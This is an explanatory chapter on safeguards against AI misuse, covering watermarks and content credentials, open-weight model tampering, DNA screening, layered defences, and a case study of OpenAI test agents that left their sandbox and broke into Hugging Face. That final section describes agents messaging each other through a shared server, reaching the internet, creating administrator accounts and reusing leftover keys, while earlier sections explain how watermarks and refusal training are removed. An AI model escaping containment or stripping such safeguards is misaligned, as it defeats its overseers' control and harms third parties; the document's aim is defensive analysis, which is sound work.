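Attestation works only if someone can query the server that runs the model, but a person who receives a video by message has only the file. Suppose that two days before an election, a video spreads in which a country's finance minister announces that banks will freeze withdrawals on Monday. The minister never said this, and someone made the video with a commercial AI generator.

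A newsroom has perhaps an hour to decide whether to report the announcement. A platform must decide whether to label the video or take it down. Months later, a court may have to decide whether the defendant made it.

These decisions depend on three claims that people often confuse: that AI made the video, that the video is false, and that a given person made it. None implies another. If the minister had really given the speech in French and used AI to dub it into German, the German video would be AI-made and true. A genuine recording from a banking crisis ten years ago, posted as today's news, would mislead people without any AI. And even if the court had proof that AI made the video, anyone with access to the generator could have made it.

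### Signed metadata, from camera to publication

Content Credentials are a signed record, stored with a media file, of where the file came from and how people changed it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) dates the standard to 2021, when six companies including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC began to develop it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, and people often call the standard C2PA too.

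Suppose that a news agency films one of the minister's real press conferences with a camera that supports C2PA:

1. The camera records details such as its model, computes a hash of the footage, and signs both with a key stored inside it.
2. An editor trims the footage. The editing software adds an entry describing the trim, with a hash of the new version and a reference to the camera's entry, and signs it.
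3. The agency signs the finished version and publishes it.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures and compares the latest hash with the file. If anyone has altered the picture since the agency signed it, the hashes will differ.

AI generators can sign their output in the same way. The Post made a clip with OpenAI's video tool Sora, and the clip's credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". If the fake speech still had a record like that, the newsroom could identify the generator in seconds.

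A valid signature does not prove that the recorded scene is real. If someone points a C2PA camera at a screen playing a fake speech, the camera will correctly sign the recording of the screen.

Signing reveals changes to the record but does not stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot, a change of file format or an ordinary upload is enough to remove it. The Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight social platforms with the default settings, and all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open, and its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI.

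Once a platform has stripped the record, the newsroom can no longer see which tool made the video or how it was later edited. The agency's genuine footage also loses its proof of origin, so the real press conference and the fake speech both arrive without credentials. One remedy is to keep a copy of the credentials in a database and hide a pointer to it in the picture, which works if the pointer survives.

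### Watermarks in text

A watermark is part of the content, so it remains when someone copies it elsewhere. Suppose a transcript written by a language model circulates with the fake video. At many points in a text, a model has several equally good choices for the next word, and normally a random number decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

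The arithmetic is easiest in a simpler scheme. At each step, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a "marked" half and an unmarked half, and the model leans towards marked words. A person writing without the key will choose marked words about half the time. In 200 words that gives 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the transcript has 130 marked words, its score is:

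(130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

By chance, a human writer would reach 130 or more in about one text in 75,000.

Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If 65 words out of 100 are marked, the proportion is the same but the score is only 3, which about one in 570 texts would reach by chance. Editing also weakens the evidence. If somebody rewrote half of the 200 words, about 115 words would be marked and the score would drop to 2.1, which about one in 50 texts would reach by chance. In practice the score would drop further, because replacing a word also changes the test for the next few words. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that a forger could have another model do the rewriting.

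Some passages can't be marked because the model has no choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, and much computer code allows as little choice. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A two-sentence quotation from the minister's supposed speech would be well below that.

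Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits the text detector to selected businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media and fact-checkers. Our newsroom could therefore apply to use it, but most of our readers could not. Limiting access helps security, because a forger with a detector could keep rewording a text until it passed.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

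An image watermark slightly alters pixels across the picture, and an audio watermark slightly alters the sound wave. A matching detector combines faint evidence from the whole file, much as the text test combines evidence from many words. It may therefore still find the pattern after cropping or compression has destroyed part of it, so the newsroom may be able to identify the generator even after a platform has stripped the metadata.

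According to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID watermark, and anyone can give an image or video to Google's Gemini and ask whether AI made it. A negative answer does not rule out a generator that uses another watermark or none.

How well these marks survive depends on what people do to the file, so calling a watermark "robust" means little without a list of the edits its maker tested. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe one method that kept an image's origin verifiable after compression and some kinds of editing. They also cite studies in which fairly simple processing removed, degraded or forged such marks, and they judge that defences lag behind attackers who adapt. Forgery matters as much as removal, because someone who adds an AI watermark to genuine footage of the minister can make the footage look fake.

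AI companies' detectors often miss content made by the companies' own tools. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers of AI media tools. Seven providers had none. In 243 tests, only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. This should be the easiest kind of detection, because each company knows which mark to look for.

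### Detectors that need no mark

If the generator added no mark, the newsroom can try software that looks for statistical differences between AI-made and human-made content. Developers train it on many examples of both, so they need no help from whoever built the generator. But the software learns the traits of the generators in its training examples, and a newer generator may have different ones. Compression during an upload can also make the differences harder to detect. A detector that scores 99 percent on familiar generators in its maker's tests might do far worse on the minister's video, and the newsroom can't tell from that score whether it will. The Post reported in 2025 that such tools had proved unreliable and that platforms had not widely deployed them.

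A court should also treat the two kinds of result differently. A text watermark's false-alarm rate follows from the design of the test, as in the calculation above. For a trained detector, somebody has to measure the rate on material like the video in dispute before a score of "92 percent AI" means much.

### How often platforms label marked content

Most people who see the minister's video will never run a check and will depend on the platform to label it. Indicator tested platform labelling by putting 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and published the results in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

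Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Some failures came from incompatible formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that Meta AI flagged its images in a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Whether a post got a label also depended on the device used to upload it. The tests used well-known commercial tools, and someone trying to deceive voters would probably strip the marks first, so the labeling rate for deceptive videos is likely to be lower.

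Platforms may also have a commercial reason not to label AI-made content. Uuk's newsletter reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. The Post describes research that found labels effective at informing people that content was fake. Labels can therefore help viewers recognise the invented speech, but may also lead them to think the minister's honest German dub is fake.

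### Why a missing mark proves nothing

An AI-made video can lack a mark for many innocent reasons, such as being made with an older generator or converted to another file format. The maker may also have chosen a tool that adds no mark. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials. People who run a generator from downloaded weights can also switch off its marking.

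In a hypothetical case, readers send the newsroom 100 suspicious videos. Fifty are fake, and 10 of those fakes still carry a readable mark. Of the 90 unmarked videos, 40 are fake, so an unmarked video is still 44 percent likely to be fake, compared with 50 percent before the check. If the newsroom treated every unmarked video as genuine, it would broadcast fakes by forgers who had taken care to avoid or remove the mark.

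Missing camera credentials don't prove that a video is fake, because most genuine phone videos have none. Indicator notes that people already dismiss real images as synthetic. A minister filmed taking a bribe could likewise claim that the video was fake.

### When a mark points to the wrong person

A watermark can identify at most the tool that was used. Anthropic says its mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and that a match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

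Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI-made. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words for the watermark to register reliably, but accepts that the concern applies to translation, where Claude chooses every word. If the minister's staff used Claude to translate a real speech, the translation would therefore test positive, and an opponent could present the result as proof that the speech was invented.

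To convict someone of making the fake video, the court would need evidence that it came from a particular generator, that a particular account produced it, and that the defendant was using that account at the time. A watermark supports only the first. Evidence for the other two has to come from the provider's records and ordinary police work, and the records can be misleading, as in the hacking campaign that used stolen API keys.

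As with request filters, false alarms add up at scale. With the one-in-75,000 cut-off, a platform that scanned 10 million human-written texts of 200 words would wrongly flag about 130. If the police found their suspect through such a scan, the odds against an innocent match would be far lower than 75,000 to one, because a scan that large was bound to turn up some innocent matches. Repetition makes false alarms more likely, because a phrase that matches the key by chance will match again each time it appears after the same words.

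A false match can lead to expulsion for a student accused of cheating or dismissal for an employee accused of leaking a forged memo. The accused cannot easily challenge the result, because the company that runs the test holds the detection key.

### The marking duties now in force

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the requirement applies from 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day, and from 2 December 2026 for older ones. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

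Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their work, have a separate duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, they must disclose when content is a deepfake, or when AI has written a text on a matter of public interest and no human has reviewed it. A campaign consultant who made the minister's video would have to label it, which would make it less likely to deceive viewers.

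About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that accepted its section on marking. Other providers must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks.

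A legal duty to mark AI output also gives a company less reason to fear losing users, because its competitors must do the same. OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less, according to Search Engine Journal.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio and offer users a visible one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Act did not cover text when it took effect, according to the National Law Review. It also exempted generators with a million or fewer monthly users, but a new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September and rewrote the rules on detection tools, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

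Platforms are the weak point in the audits, and Article 50 does not require them to mark or label videos they only carry for others. California has gone further. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summarises a 2025 amendment that, from 1 January 2027, requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must give users the option of including a hidden disclosure in what they capture.

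The European rules do not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or those built solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt from the duties on deployers. The Act would therefore not require a private citizen who made the minister's video as a prank to label it, though the generator's provider would still have to mark it. Content available before 2 August 2026 does not need a mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Open-source generators are not exempt from Article 50.

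## What can be done when the model is beyond its developer's control?

A person who runs a downloaded image generator can switch off its watermark, and most other safeguards around a model are as easy to avoid. A hosted chatbot's filter runs on the company's servers, so it does not apply when someone runs the model at home. The company also has no log of what that person asks and no account to suspend.

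A developer can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company has no way to recall. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere.

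One safeguard that stays with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, and this can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

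A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same freedom, and probably a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers with little money can study the model or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, depending on the ability. A dangerous ability that a hosted model has today may therefore be available for download within a year.

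### What a developer can build into the weights

Any protection in the weights has to survive further training by strangers, and most methods don't. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. This is probably because training a finished model to withhold an ability usually hides the ability without removing it.

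The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, first removed documents likely to teach biology relevant to weapons.

Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist keywords. The strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version, which they used only in the final phase, passed the flagged documents to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing that training required.

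The researchers then gave the models exam questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. A model could score 46 percent on the original exam by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not visibly drop.

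The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly wore away the protections the researchers had added after training.

Ten thousand training steps cost little to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and some attackers have neither. The protection therefore comes mainly from the scarcity of data and skill.

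### Stronger methods, tested on small models

Filtering whole documents out of training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30.

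The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach it. Teaching it medicine took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can recognise it well enough to refuse. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

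In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. At about 1 billion weights, matching an unfiltered model then took 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as it did with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may continue to grow with size, but they trained no model nearly as large as the leading open ones. Even with the twentyfold increase, the fine-tuning required only 2.1 million tokens, or the text of perhaps 20 books.

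That figure can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies removed different subjects and measured recovery differently. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a field with dozens of proposed defences and no consistent way to compare them, and offers a shared set of nine attacks, tried on 21 models. Developers rarely report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

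The evidence is less encouraging for specialised biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins about the same, but restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80.

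Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a good reason to have it, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models in which separate modules absorb most of the knowledge of virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the full model to vetted laboratories over the internet. One training run produced five versions at about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. Removing a module resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but only when the attacker had little data. A related method may cope better with human error. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), this method removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did when some of the dangerous documents were mislabelled.

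### When the user supplies the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. The researchers then added a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, and those models resisted answering even with the passage. But no combination of defences stopped every attack they tried.

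O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could have read it without a model. That is a fair point when reading the passage is enough, but a novice may need the model to explain it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be bad at searching for information about it, as human novices are. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

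The approach suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It is much harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and the people who repair software need the same knowledge. It is useless against fraud, since the thousand false payment letters in the earlier example required only ordinary business English.

### Adapting to models that nobody can recall

Casper and Mindermann call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, but they conclude that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should therefore also prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. They compare this to climate change, where cutting emissions tackles the cause and adaptation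 reduces the impact of the change that still occurs.

Bernardi and colleagues base their main argument on the falling cost of training. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the trend continues, even a rule that every current developer obeyed would eventually have to cover small firms and private individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They add that restrictions on a model obstruct good uses as well as bad ones, whereas adaptation could make open release safer.

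Adaptation can be divided into three kinds, depending on how far the harm has progressed. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personal emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping someone will reveal a password.

- *Avoid* the harmful use, by making staff contact details harder to find or by making punishment likely enough to deter the criminal.
- *Defend* against it once the emails arrive, by training staff to recognise them and letting only a few people open sensitive files.
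- *Remedy* the damage after a break-in. The company might have placed false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer could not trust what the criminal sold.

None of these measures requires control over the model. Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and make no claim about how well they work, so the case for adaptation depends on evidence for particular defences.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

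A model can give advice about a virus, but someone who wanted to build one from scratch would also need its genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer asks for, whichever model the customer used.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks on orders for synthetic nucleic acids. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and judges whether the stated purpose is plausible. The software performs well on known sequences. NIST, the US standards agency, sent a blind test to the developers of screening tools, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern.

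AI tools that design proteins make the comparison less reliable, because a new design may resemble nothing in the database. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial screening systems in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study in *Science*. They used AI-made variants of known dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, and thousands went undetected. The researchers and the suppliers then updated the software, and in a second trial it caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

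The study therefore shows that an update helped, but the two results count different things, so they don't give a simple before-and-after rate. It is also unclear how many of the variants would be functional proteins. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, two of the four updated tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The other two improved after a further upgrade.

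Google DeepMind has proposed another aid to screening, a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. The watermark would help a company recognise designs from cooperating tools, but, as with other watermarks, someone could avoid it by running an open design tool without it.

Screening began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009, according to *ADAPT*. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last parts applying from October 2027. The biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*.

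The same article lists gaps in the policy. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, a limit that the biologist Kevin Esvelt criticises. It does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and NIST, which has to enforce it, has received no matching funds. Above all, it does not bind buyers who have no federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close that last gap and that the text for such a law already exists.

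*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward their own guidance or legislation. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

The share of suppliers that screen matters as much as how accurately they do it, because a supplier that doesn't screen catches nothing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a Sentinel Bio post, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nearly one supplier in five might still not screen, so they add that a malicious buyer should be unable to tell which ones.

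Screening also doesn't stop anyone from obtaining or altering a pathogen without ordering DNA. For this reason, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

### Finding software flaws before attackers do

An attacker often breaks into a computer through a flaw in its software. Once the owner installs a patch, no attacker can use that flaw, including those with models that nobody monitors.

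AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Google's agent Big Sleep reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

Finding software flaws protects nobody until they are repaired. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, then write and test a repair, which every user has to install. AI can speed up some of this work. In the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, leading AI companies helped develop systems for securing critical software. Another government project, TRACTOR, aims to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

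Attackers can use the same search to find flaws, so it matters who gets the stronger model first. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage AI companies to provide their systems for defence. Because widely available models lag behind the best ones, defenders with early access could find and repair flaws before most attackers had a model able to find them. Anthropic already requires organisations to apply for Mythos, its model with looser cyber safeguards.

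Early access helps little where repairs are slow. Suppose a hosted model can find a new kind of flaw in January and an open model can do the same by June. A software company that sends out automatic updates has time to protect its customers, but a hospital that updates its equipment each September does not. The hospital has to limit the damage in other ways, such as separating its networks so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, and keeping backups offline.

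### Checking a payment through a second channel

The fraudster's letters told a building company's clients that the company had changed banks. A client can check this by telephoning the company on the number in the original contract and asking whether the account has changed. This is safer than studying the letter for signs of AI, because the letter is the evidence that the fraudster controls best, while even a model that writes very well cannot affect who answers the telephone.

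The check works only if the second channel is independent of the first. A number printed in the letter would connect the client to the fraudster, and a reply by email is no safer if the fraudster has broken into the company's email. An incoming call proves little, since AI can imitate a voice. The client has to call a number they already had before the letter arrived.

Identity checks can follow the same principle. Before moving money, a bank can ask the customer to approve the request on a device registered earlier. Bengio and colleagues list multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, among the measures that reduce account break-ins. This check can still fail if a criminal persuades the customer to approve the request, as when victims completed genuine identity checks on a lookalike site.

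Every such check takes up honest people's time, so a bank would probably reserve it for unusual payments, such as the first large transfer to a new account. Holding that transfer for a day would give the client time to discover any fraud while the bank could still stop the payment.

### Whether defenders have enough time

A fraudster can use a new model the day it is released, while a bank may need months to change its payment system and train its staff. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than society can respond. They note that effective measures against smoking came decades after it was found to be harmful. A slow response is especially harmful when the damage is permanent.

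Their reply is staged release, in which a developer first offers the model to a small group, then to the public over the internet, and publishes the weights only later, if at all. At each stage the developer can watch how people use the model, strengthen the safeguards, and warn those who will have to defend themselves. Casper and colleagues recommend the same approach for open-weight models, because the developer can change its mind until the final stage.

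Staged release can end early against the developer's wishes. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. A competitor can also publish a similar model. Waiting then protects nobody, and the developer can argue that its own release adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that many such small additions can add up to a large risk.

The time is also useful only if somebody pays to prepare. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most of these defences work against AI-enabled harm, and known spending on them is small compared with investment in AI. AI developers bear only part of the losses when their models cause harm, and a hospital or bank that strengthens its defences also benefits others who paid nothing.

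The delay that staged release must provide depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw. The American policy on DNA orders allows 340 days for a rule that covers only some buyers. By Casper and Mindermann's estimate, open models could match today's best closed ones before that period ends.

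## How much protection do several imperfect checks give together?

Every check described so far lets some attacks through. The usual answer is to use several together, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. Security engineers call this defence in depth. How well it works depends on how often each check fails, and even more on whether the checks fail on the same attacks.

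### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a company has three checks (an input filter, an output filter and a review of accounts) and that each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 0.1 percent, or 10 attacks in 10,000.

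Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks share a trait that defeats all three checks, such as a disguise that none of them can read. Each check still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, so it misses 500 of the 9,500 attacks without the trait. The share that gets past all three is:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

About 501 attacks in 10,000 now succeed, fifty times as many as before, even though each check scores the same in its own tests. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to send the same attacks through all three checks together. In a trial of 1,000 attacks, it should expect about one success if the failures are independent and about 50 if they are not.

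The shared trait also affects which check the company should add next. A fourth check that misses only 10 percent of attacks but has the same blind spot would stop one or two of the 501. A check that misses half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would stop about 250.

Even 5 percent may be too low, because it is the share in the company's sample, and attackers will use the disguise more once they learn that it works. If half of them adopt it, about half of all attacks will succeed.

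### Where shared failures come from

Two filters built on the same model tend to miss the same attacks and raise the same false alarms. Likewise, if a company tunes all its checks on the same collection of test attacks, they may all be weak against an attack that the collection omits.

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee independence either. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how the testing organisation ETS looked for cheating in an English test that people took to qualify for British visas. Software compared voices across recordings, and two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of recordings, a rate so high that everyone should have realised something was wrong with it. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and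 began deportations. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much and started from its verdict, so their two checks largely depended on the first.

A wrong result from a test before release can weaken several later checks at once, because developers use the result to decide how strong the other safeguards must be. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release if a model recognises the test. A developer misled in this way might install a weaker filter, review fewer accounts and publish the weights. This risk is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' overall conclusion that existing measures will not prevent every incident. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

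### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and relied on containment instead. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and could fetch software only through approved internal services. Security tools monitored the network, and staff were on call.

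The agents began using one of those services, a software server, to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They were looking for answers to their test tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that people or monitors noticed something wrong four times.

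| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the scanning to the test and let the test continue |
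| 5 July | Monitors raised an alert after the agents overloaded the server | Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, some private data and a large number of credentials. Three of the four warnings came before the agents regained access. Detection had at least partly worked, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the alerts meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised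 internet access and the decision to stop the tests.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitors, which use AI to sort real warnings from routine noise. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. Because the intrusion had spread during a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day.

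The agents' speed was part of the difficulty. The Decoder reports that they took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, roughly five a minute. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the record with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

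The containment failed so widely because much of it depended on one server. The agents used it to reach the internet and to communicate with each other, so two kinds of isolation failed together. Many of them also shared one set of credentials for the server, and in June some agents used those credentials to gain administrator access. OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls.

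The clean-up was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Rebuilding the servers restored control of them but could not make the copied data private again, and agents had already posted some of it publicly.

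OpenAI later tried the safeguards that had been missing. In preliminary experiments, its usual product instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them. Its ordinary cyber filters would also have flagged the test itself, so developers run such tests without them and need stronger containment instead.

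Most of this history comes from OpenAI. Three outside investigators worked at the company over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they studied the agents' behaviour, not how the company handled the alerts.

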